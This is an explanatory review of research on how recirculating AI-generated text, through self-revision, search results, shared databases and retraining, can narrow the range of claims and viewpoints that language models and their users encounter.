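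Outside feedback does add evidence. When the researchers told the models whether each multiple-choice answer was right, all five did better than with unaided revision, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 79.1% to 86.5%. Much of the gain came from models keeping answers that were already correct. When told that an answer was wrong, GPT-4o found the right one 33% of the time, no better than guessing among the other three options, and Llama and Mistral found it 17% of the time.

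Feedback on an essay would have to be more specific. If a model's case for closing the high street leaves out deliveries, telling it that the case is incomplete might only prompt it to expand on trade. Asking about deliveries would direct it to the gap. When a model stops making changes, that does not necessarily mean its answer has improved. In DeVilling's experiment, the amount of text that changed per round fell by 55% over repeated self-criticism, but accuracy in arithmetic and code did not improve.

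### How much of this is narrowing of perspective

The table shows which experiments repeat the process and which measure claims or stance.

| Study | Passes | Does it measure claims or stance? | Does it do both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues, essays on money | One writing session | Yes, stance | No |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, essays on cars | 1 | Only through examples | No |
| *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* | 1 | Yes, changes of side | No |
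| van Nuenen | 1 | No, style and narration | No |
| Inoshita and colleagues | 1 | Partly, viewpoints within each essay | No |
| *CLEAR* | 1 | Partly, number of premises | No |
| *From 'May' to 'Is'* | Up to 5 | Partly, certainty of claims | Partly |
| Tao and colleagues | Up to 5 | No, correctness of answers | No |
| DeVilling | 10 | No, amount of change and correctness | No |
| Perez and colleagues | 50 | No, tone, difficulty and length | No |
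| Mohamed and colleagues | 100 | Yes, factual claims | Yes, for facts |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | 100 | Yes, facts, viewpoints and arguments | Yes |

There is good evidence that a single rewrite can change an author's claims, and that repeated rewriting can distort facts and make tentative claims sound more certain. The evidence that rewriting narrows the range of viewpoints comes mainly from Ghafouri and Ferrara, who used one model and an instruction that invited omissions. It's reasonable to expect some narrowing when a model repeatedly summarises or relays a debate, but there is still only indirect evidence that it happens when the rewrite is supposed to preserve the full meaning.

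A direct test would start with letters from many people on both sides of the high-street question. Researchers would have a model rewrite each letter 50 times, telling it to keep every claim, and would count the distinct claims across the whole collection after each round. They would also need to record how many letters switched sides in each direction, since the collection could keep all its arguments even if most of the letters ended up on one side.

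## Answering from retrieved articles that the model wrote

A chatbot that searches the web can retrieve its own claims without anyone feeding a draft back to it. If someone publishes its list of the best restaurants in San Francisco as a blog post, a later search may find that post, and the chatbot then answers partly from its own list.

A loop like this can lose rare views quickly because the model reads only a few documents at a time. If 10% of sources recommend a restaurant, the probability that ten random sources all leave it out is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35. For a hundred sources, the probability is about 0.00003.

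Keeping the old pages online also gives less protection than keeping old text in a training corpus. A retrained model learns from every document in the corpus, but a search tool passes on only the ten or so passages that best match the question. The old pages can all stay online without any of them reaching the prompt.

Real searches may favour pages that models wrote. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions, then added articles by GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, one at a time. When half of the pages were synthetic, the synthetic pages took 68% of the top ten places in a keyword-based search, and 76% when a language model did the ranking. The accuracy of the final answers hardly changed, so a company that monitored only accuracy wouldn't notice the shift. Part of the advantage came from the prompt, which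 told the model to write like a search-optimisation specialist and use keywords from the original pages. The synthetic articles were also correct more often than the originals (67% against 52%), which is a good reason to rank them higher.

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) added generated answers to a search index over ten rounds. By the end, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results, and the wording of the top five had become more alike. Five models were adding texts, so each question probably had about 50 generated texts by then, enough to fill the list by number alone. The effect on errors is more worrying. In the early rounds, when the model got a question wrong, the top five results often still included the right answer. By the tenth round they almost never did in such cases, so the model had little chance of correcting itself.

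### Three versions of the loop

Druck and Smith ran the full loop on 1,019 questions. Most asked for a comparison of named things, such as restaurants or video games. The rest asked for general advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. They left out questions with one correct answer, because everyone should get the same answer to those.

Each run started with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for the question. In every round, the model answered the question ten times from the pages in its prompt. The same model then expanded one or more of these answers into articles, which entered the next round in one of three ways:

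- In "replace all", new articles took the place of every page in the prompt. These runs lasted up to 10 rounds.
- In "replace one", a single new article took the place of one original page per round, for up to 20 rounds.
- In "search", a new article joined a pool that still held all the original pages, and a search picked the ten best-matching passages from the pool. These runs lasted up to 30 rounds.

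A comparison question counted as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things. For advice questions, GPT-5.2 checked ten of the 45 possible pairs of answers, and the two answers in every pair had to be paraphrases of each other. If one answer differed from the other nine, this check would miss it only about 8% of the time.

The table shows the percentage of questions that had collapsed in the first round, before the model saw any of its own articles, and in the last round.

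| Design | Model | Comparisons: first round | Comparisons: last round | Advice: first round | Advice: last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0 | 88.1 | 29.8 | 91.2 |
| Replace one | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0 | 88.1 | 21.1 | 94.7 |
| Replace one | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.3 | 80.0 | 6.7 | 68.9 |
| Replace one | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7 | 91.7 | 11.1 | 97.8 |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2.0 | 77.2 | 31.6 | 75.4 |
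| Search | GPT-5.2 | 7.0 | 73.9 | 7.8 | 83.3 |

Overall, 1,216 of the 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse, compared with about 8% in the first round. More than half of the simulations are in the last row of the table, so the overall figure mainly reflects GPT-5.2 in the search design. For advice questions, GPT-5.2 Chat often gave ten equivalent answers before the loop began, so the high final figures for those questions overstate the loop's effect.

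The search design is the most realistic of the three. Keeping the original pages in the pool throughout gave little protection, since about three quarters of the comparison questions still collapsed.

In the second round of "replace one", the prompt held one self-written article among five to ten pages, and the share of collapsed comparison questions had risen from 3.0% to 22.8%. Replacing every page raised it to 28.7%, so a single self-written article had about three quarters of the effect of replacing them all.

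The answers could also change completely. When the model was first asked for the best video games of all time, all ten of its answers named *Half-Life*. By the tenth round of "replace all", none of the answers mentioned *Half-Life*, and they all listed the same games in the same order in almost the same words.

The first round supports the control runs, in which answers kept varying without articles the model had written. A detector classified about 40% of the original pages for the comparison questions as AI-generated, yet only about 3% of those questions had collapsed. Machine-written text in the prompt was therefore not enough to make the answers identical.

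### Why one article counts for so much

The model cited its own articles far more often than the other pages. In the second round of "replace one", the citation rate was 38.9% for self-written articles, 9.4% for AI-generated originals and 7.4% for human-written originals.

Differences in rated quality explain only part of the gap in citation rates between self-written articles and originals. GPT-5.2 rated every page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and the self-written articles scored higher on most of them, especially on answering the question directly. When Druck and Smith compared only pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the gap narrowed, but the citation rate was still 38.2% for self-written articles and 13.3% for originals. In a regression that adjusted for all eight scores, being self-written added 26 percentage points to the citation rate, while being AI-generated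 added nothing.

Druck and Smith take this as a sign of self-bias, meaning that the model prefers its own answer in its own style. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the answer or the style matters more, and that they can't rule out another quality they didn't measure. The way the articles were written may matter, because each one, unlike any original page, both answers the exact question in the prompt and draws together the other pages the model is reading. A person given ten pages and one good summary of them might also cite the summary most.

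Research on models as judges gives some support to this simpler explanation. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that much of the self-preference in earlier tests came from models' uncertainty about which answer was better. Correcting for this uncertainty removed nearly 99% of the self-preference on a set of maths problems, but a clear self-preference remained on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

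The self-bias account fits Claude Sonnet 4.5 especially poorly. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), it had the strongest bias against its own text of 20 models. Yet it cited its own articles disproportionately in the retrieval loop, and more than 90% of its runs collapsed. Judging two answers is a different task from choosing sources, so self-bias could still play a role, but a general preference for its own writing is an unlikely explanation.

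Older models also showed no general self-preference when they answered from documents. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of passages and checked which passage each model relied on. The synthetic passages were paraphrases of human ones, so they contained no new summary and no answer the model had worked out earlier. The result is what one would expect if those features cause the extra citations.

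A direct test would have a different model write the article from the same pages with the same prompt. If the first model cited that article just as often, authorship would not be the cause. The practical danger would then be greater, because any model's article could narrow every other model's answers.

### Chance picks the names

Druck and Smith ran the Twitch question nine times and each run ended with different streamers, so which streamers remain evidently depends a good deal on chance.

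But chance can't explain why the answers settled so quickly. Suppose a name appears in half of the first ten answers, and the next round copies frequencies with only random variation. The name then has about a 0.2% chance of appearing in all or none of the next ten answers. If three such names vary independently, the chance that they all settle together is less than one in 100 million. In "replace all", a quarter of the comparison questions collapsed after a single round. Some of them must have been close to agreement already, but random variation alone probably didn't produce so many collapses.

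The temperature was 1.0, so the decoding settings weren't sharpening the probabilities either. A more likely cause is the way models combine sources. A name generally appeared in more answers than pages, and the number of answers levelled off once about five of the ten pages mentioned the name. A name in half of the pages can therefore appear in nearly all of the answers, and then in nearly all of the articles based on them. Other names drop out because an answer can only fit a limited number.

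This is a directed pull towards whatever is already common in the prompt, not towards particular names. Random differences in the first rounds decide which streamers get ahead, and the pull then takes them to 100%. Chance and the pull both contribute to the narrowing, and a larger set of pages would weaken only the effect of chance.

Names that appeared in few of the first answers, or far down the list, disappeared most often, but even names in all ten disappeared 7% to 10% of the time. Questions whose first answers contained more distinct names were less likely to collapse, though the correlation was modest (−0.34).

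### How far the simulations resemble the web

The simulations added no new human articles as they ran. On the real web, critics keep visiting restaurants and streamers keep gaining and losing viewers. Druck and Smith left out new articles because including them would have required many more assumptions. As with retraining, a steady supply of fresh text might stop the narrowing before complete collapse, if the search finds it.

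The prompt for writing articles also included the instruction "Do not change the answer; just expand it into an online article." Each article was therefore a longer copy of one answer, whereas a blogger using a chatbot's list might add a favourite restaurant or remove one that had closed. However, some of the researchers' choices slowed the collapse. In early trials, answers converged faster when the model received its raw answers instead of articles, or when it received longer passages in the search design.

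A model from the same family as the main test models also judged whether answers were the same, extracted the names and scored the pages. Measures that don't rely on that judge still showed narrowing, since the number of different words fell and the embeddings of the answers moved closer together. The exact collapse rates are less certain, particularly for the advice questions, which had no names to compare.

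The researchers also have a commercial interest in the subject. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) points out that Druck is chief AI officer and Smith is chief executive of Graphite, which advises companies on how to appear in AI search results. They have published their raw data, so others can check the results. OpenAI told Axios that it constantly refines its search indexing, ranking and model behaviour. Commercial systems may already have safeguards that the simulations lacked.

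### How many cited pages are AI-generated

The loop can only occur if search results include model-written pages, and many seem to be there. Druck and Smith estimate that 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited when answering their questions were AI-generated in January 2026, and 42.7% in June. The June estimate was 45.8% for comparison questions, which marketers target, and 27.5% for advice questions.

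Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* used a detector called GPTZero and counted its "mixed" label, for text that is partly human, as AI-generated. In Graphite's test, the detector wrongly flagged 1.4% of articles published before ChatGPT and missed fewer than 0.1% of articles that current models wrote from summaries. When the research group Epoch AI tested GPTZero independently in June 2026, the detector flagged none of 495 human passages but missed 11% of AI passages that imitated a particular author's style. Neither test covered AI text that a person had edited, which must be common online.

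Other estimates are much lower. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and found that about 16% of the cited sources were AI-generated. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* used data from 2025 and a different detector, and put the share at 18% for articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity. Detection errors of one or two points can't explain a gap this large. The choice of questions probably explains much of it, since a question about the best running shoes brings up far more marketing copy than one about air pollution.

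None of these figures measures how many pages came from the answering model's own reply to the same question, the kind of page that caused the collapse. Filtering out AI-generated pages might help, but it would miss an article that a person wrote about restaurants a chatbot had chosen.

So far, live search engines don't seem to have collapsed. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026. They asked each engine 200 questions, repeating each question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the US. Two answers to the same question named different items first 32% of the time. An engine returned the same list all 50 times in only about 5% of cases.

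These answers all date from one week, so they can't show whether variety is shrinking. An engine can also vary its answers while always leaving out the same thing. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put the buffalo race Kambala first every time. Perplexity gave the same three sports every time, and Kambala was not among them.

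### When outside sources keep arriving

In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) ran a loop with a continuing supply of outside sources. The experiment covered 12 facts, each with a true and a false version. For example, NASA held a briefing about Mars in Washington in 2015, and in the false version the briefing was in Houston.

Four models wrote short articles from a set of twelve texts. In every round, six of the texts gave the false version, two gave the true one, and two provided background. The last two were the model's own articles from the previous round in the recirculation condition, and more outside texts, mostly with the false version, in the other condition. Results for the two conditions diverged in the third round, and the table shows those from the fifth.

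| Articles out of 96 that | With outside texts only | With recirculated articles |
|---|---|---|
| contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| contain it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| endorse it | 22 | 14 |
| adopt the correct version | 25 | 22 |

With recirculation, the false claims appeared in more articles, but fewer articles endorsed them. For example, a model would turn a plain statement that the briefing took place in Houston into a report that most community posts placed it there. This sounds more careful, but the next writer still sees "Houston" in the article. The spread of the error would show up in a count of claims, but measuring only stance would make the change look like an improvement.

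The evidence for this pattern is modest. Only the increase in the first row is statistically clear, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 14 percentage points. The intervals for the other three differences include zero. Six of the seven additional articles with a false claim came from one model, Kimi-K2.6. There was also little room for an increase, because the outside texts favoured the false version three to one and 85 articles already contained it.

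Liu then tested whether the wording of earlier articles caused later ones to repeat the errors. Where an article mentioned a false detail without endorsing or rejecting it, Liu replaced the detail with a vaguer phrase such as "one location". This made almost no difference for the 12 facts. In two rounds of testing, 35 and 36 of 48 articles repeated the false claim when the detail was left in, and 36 did in both rounds when it was replaced. The writers could still find the detail in the outside texts.

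Outside sources therefore don't automatically correct a loop, because they can bring back an error as easily as a lost fact. The experiment didn't measure the variety of claims in the articles, so it can't show whether outside sources would have prevented the collapse that Druck and Smith found.

### Several models with one database

Different models can also converge if they read one another's answers. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave three small models, from American, Chinese and French companies, a shared database of 20 posts about cryptocurrencies. Seven posts were positive, seven neutral and six negative. At each step, every model read a random half of the database and wrote 40 one-sentence answers about the future of Bitcoin. One answer from each model then went into the database. After 60 steps, the models had written about 90% of the posts.

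The models' first answers were quite different. Llama predicted the price would stay around $30,000, DeepSeek's model wrote about companies such as PayPal and Tesla, and Mistral mentioned new digital currencies. By the end, all three wrote nearly the same sentence about mainstream adoption, institutions, regulation, volatility and security. The overall distance between the average embeddings of the models' answers fell from about 20 to about 5.

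Each final sentence covered several themes, so an answer read on its own didn't look narrow. But the specific points, such as the price forecast and the company names, had disappeared, and so had the differences between the models. Someone who consulted all three would have received the same opinion from each.

Recirculation may not have caused all of this convergence. Each model read ten posts at the start and about a hundred at the end. Small random sets of posts tend to differ more by chance than large ones do, so the answers might have become more alike even if people had written every new post. A run with a growing database of human posts would separate the two effects. The experiment also used only one question.

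Wang and colleagues prove that the expected differences between the models shrink to zero in a simplified statistical version of this system. Models can agree without becoming narrow, though. For example, if three models each gave optimistic answers half the time and pessimistic answers the other half, the distance between their averages would be zero. But in the experiment with language models, each model's 40 answers also ended up tightly clustered.

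## Several models, their users and the range of claims

People can look beyond a narrow source. Someone who finds a chatbot's account of a high-street closure too thin can read the council's consultation papers or ask a different chatbot. Whether society's knowledge narrows along with a model's output therefore depends on how often people consult other sources, and on whether a different chatbot's answer would differ from the first.

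### When cheap answers crowd out rare knowledge

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates 25 learners who, in each round, can pay for a sample from the full range of knowledge, buy a cheaper one from an AI, or learn nothing. The model represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. The AI supplies only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre, which leaves out more than 40% of the curve. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge.

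Learners earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the full curve. As rare knowledge becomes scarcer, finding it earns more, and learners who notice this will pay for full sources again, so rare knowledge can recover. But they can't see a sample's value in advance, and they adjust their estimates only gradually as they see what earlier samples earned.

Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the full curve on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when the AI cost as much as full sources, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when it was half the price. The paper's main result is that a 20% discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount. It gives a ratio of 3.2 for the half-price AI, but the measured gaps imply about 4.4.

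The losses build up because, every ten rounds, a new generation assumes that public knowledge is all there is to know, and the AI's limits shrink to match. If everyone used only the AI, the spread of a bell curve would fall to 42% of its original width after one reset, 17% after two and 7% after three. Without resets, the tails get thinner but the problem doesn't keep getting worse. A complete reset is a strong assumption, since newcomers can still find old books. Peterson suggests that a reset could also represent AI systems summarising one another's summaries, which could happen much faster than a change of human generations.

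The outcome also depends on how much the AI leaves out and how quickly people notice. If the AI covers everything within two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. Faster learning can also make up for a larger discount. Real models leave things out too. When Peterson repeatedly asked two small models to list twenty languages, they named Italian hundreds of times and a sign language once, although about as many people use sign languages as speak Italian.

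Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use the term "knowledge collapse" for a different process, in which shared knowledge could shrink even if the AI's advice were excellent. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis learns about one patient and also adds a little to what other doctors know. If an AI supplies the diagnosis, the doctor may make less effort, and other doctors lose that contribution. In their model, general knowledge can eventually vanish, but only if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that summaries of the model often omit this condition.

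### Why another chatbot may give the same answer

Switching chatbots gives users more varied answers only if the chatbots favour different ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They ran more than 70 models and examined 25 in detail, with 50 answers per model to each request. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

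Asking a second model, rather than asking the first one again, adds variety only to the extent that the two tend to give different answers. Suppose that every model compares time to a river in 80% of its metaphors for time. Five answers from one model will all use a river about 33% of the time, and so will one answer from each of five models. If one of those five models used a river only 10% of the time, the chance that all five answers use one would drop to about 4%.

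Jiang and colleagues don't know why the models are so similar. The models may share training data or have had similar preference training, or some may have learned from text that other models wrote. Only the last explanation would involve model output returning as input.

The similarity scores also exaggerate how often the models' answers express the same idea. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. Even pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between models. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in the original study, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety.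 The models' answers are therefore more alike than the shared request alone would explain, but scores above 0.8 are only two to three times as common, a much smaller difference than it first appears.

Schaeffer and colleagues also used a model to label the things that time was compared to in 750 metaphors from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 81% of the answers. The models also compared time to 36 other things, including a glacier and a pickpocket, but 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. Asking one chatbot for a list might therefore add more variety than asking several chatbots for one metaphor each, although the researchers didn't compare these approaches.

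They did test different wordings of the request. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea's share of the answers that the labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, but that rise could be due to chance.

We don't know whether people would do better. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so they might overuse it as well. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from people online, but didn't use them as a comparison because they suspected that most came from language models.

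### Beliefs that circulate between users and a chatbot

A chatbot that learns from its users can repeat their beliefs back to them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which people become confident of a false belief because they mistake this repetition for independent evidence.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 people make observations and tell a chatbot what they believe. The chatbot combines their beliefs and reports the result, and each person treats the report as new evidence, although it already includes what that person said earlier. Let λ<sub>1</sub> be the weight the chatbot gives to each person's belief and λ<sub>2</sub> the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. Each trip from the chatbot to its users and back multiplies the recycled confidence by

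(N − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>.

If this number is less than 1, the recycled confidence fades and fresh observations lead everyone to the truth. If it is greater than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 users, weights of 0.1 on each side make the number exactly 1. That threshold seems worryingly low for a chatbot with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger.

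They then simulated the loop with language models. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, each started with a written opinion on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Another copy played an expert who read all the opinions and summarized them, and the 100 copies revised their opinions after reading the summary. After 200 rounds, the opinions on all four topics had converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. One topic was whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg's decision not to retire made her legacy a failure, and the average opinion on it moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

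This shows that such a loop can eliminate disagreement among copies of a model, but it's weak evidence about people. The copies were told to consult the expert and received no new evidence during the discussion. Since one model wrote both the opinions and the summaries, its tendencies may also have determined which views prevailed.

Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety in these subjects fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5.

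They also checked whether the trend changed when the website switched to a newer version of a model, which might have learned from more recent users. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could study, but for one of them, other measures showed no clear change. When they followed the most active users and adjusted for differences between them, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

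Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. The data don't show that the new versions had learned from these users, or that the users had changed their minds. Someone's questions could also cover a narrower range of concepts because they had started using the chatbot for different tasks.

### When more models help

Several models might lose less than a single model if each preserves something that the others miss. Hodel and West (2025) tested this over ten rounds of retraining in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They use "epistemic diversity" to mean the number of different models, not the variety of claims.

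The researchers divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its own part. The copies then wrote continuations of Wikipedia passages. The researchers pooled and shuffled these texts, divided them equally among the copies, and trained the copies again.

A single model did best at first because it had trained on all the real text, but averaged over ten rounds, a group of four had the lowest perplexity on real Wikipedia text they hadn't seen. The group of 16 started badly, since each model had only a sixteenth of the data, but it improved while the single model got worse. With larger models of 350 million parameters each, the group of 16 did best over the ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with real text in every round made the differences smaller but hardly changed the best number of models.

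Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text that resembles what it would write anyway, while another model's text may contain something new. Dividing the data also means each model trains on a smaller amount of bad text in later rounds. In follow-up tests, the size of the training sets couldn't explain the whole benefit. But the experiment measured only perplexity, so it doesn't show that a group of models preserves more opinions.

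In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) show how knowledge can pass between models. They trained three copies of a small model on different subjects, two on separate collections of science questions and one on school maths. Over 15 generations, each copy then trained on a mixture of its original data and text generated by all three. When half of the mixture was synthetic, a model's loss on another model's subject fell from about 3 to about 2, roughly the same as the loss of the model first trained on that subject.

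The models became more alike because they had learned from one another, which doesn't have to reduce the range of claims they can make as a group. Suppose three chatbots can each give a different objection to closing the high street. If they exchange objections, all three will give the same answer, but it will contain three objections instead of one. The group loses variety only if some objections disappear in the exchange.

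The benefit depends on keeping real data. In Vu and colleagues' theoretical analysis, small to moderate amounts of shared synthetic text improve all the models, especially if a large part of each model's original data is private. If all the training text is synthetic, the errors keep growing, as they do for a single model. Liu and Han point out that every model in this experiment contributed equally, whereas on the web a few popular chatbots probably write most of the text.

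Keeping models specialised may also help people learn from them. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model a society in which people repeatedly average their beliefs with those of people they trust. An AI combines everyone's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. If it updates too quickly, it keeps relearning beliefs it helped form, and no choice of training weights reliably improves learning across different societies. Separate systems that learn from people who know a particular place or topic reliably improve learning, and replacing them with one general system makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic. With a single AI, everyone in the model ends up agreeing anyway, so the result is about how accurate the shared belief is, not how many views survive.

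Extra models help when they bring different knowledge and keep access to it. Sixteen chatbots that draw on the same data and favour the same answers would add little, even if they had different brand names.

### Counting the claims in released models

Wright and colleagues directly tested whether the chatbots people use have been getting narrower, which laboratory experiments on small models can't show. The 27 models they tested came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families and were released between late 2022 and 2025. The researchers asked about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Berlin Wall, using 200 differently worded requests for each. The 1.7 million answers contained 70 million claims, which they grouped by meaning to estimate the effective number of distinct claims about each topic.

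Wright and colleagues estimated each sample's coverage, the share of the model's future claims that would already be in the sample. If 100 of 1,000 claims appear only once, coverage is usually about 90%. They then reduced the larger samples until all the models had the same coverage. Collecting the same number of claims from every model would not have been enough for a fair comparison, because a repetitive model soon runs out of new claims while a varied one would keep producing them if asked for more.

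Newer models generally produced more distinct claims than older ones of similar size, except in the Qwen family. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains over their predecessors. GPT-5 was the most varied model, with an average score of 2,621, but the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, about 19% higher. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results had the lowest coverage and so had more claims still unseen.

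Models typically scored 940 without search results, and giving them search results raised the score by about 657. The benefit depended on how varied the pages were. The pages came from a US search, and topics about the US gained more than topics about most other countries. Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit could disappear if model-written pages come to dominate the sources.

Larger models scored lower than smaller ones from the same generation. The researchers suspect that large models memorise more and so return to the same material. Alternatively, small models may make more things up, which would also raise their scores. This could explain the increase over time too, but only if newer models make up more than older ones.

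The added variety is also uneven. For topics from eight countries, the researchers checked which of the models' claims appeared in English Wikipedia and which in the local-language version. The models covered a significantly wider range of claims from the English version in five of the countries, and the local version was not ahead in any. A chatbot can therefore give more varied answers about a Brazilian politician while leaving out much of what Brazilians have written. The requests were all in English, so asking in Portuguese might give a different result.

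These findings are consistent with the Artificial Hivemind study. A model can keep giving the same metaphor when someone repeats one request and still make many different claims across 200 requests about democracy. Someone who asks about democracy only once won't see most of that variety.

The rise counts against the simple forecast that each new model will know a narrower range of things than the last. Model-written text spread across the web during these years, so if it were steadily narrowing every new model, later models should have scored lower. Either the effect was small or something else more than offset it.

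But between versions, developers added new human text and changed how they selected data and trained their models, so this wasn't a closed loop, in which each model learns only from the one before. A new version could gain many claims from newly digitised books and lose a few because of the synthetic text in its training data, and its score would still rise. The topics were also well known enough to have reasonably developed Wikipedia articles, so the scores can't show whether the models were losing claims about obscure subjects, such as a village bypass, where a closed loop would probably cause losses first.
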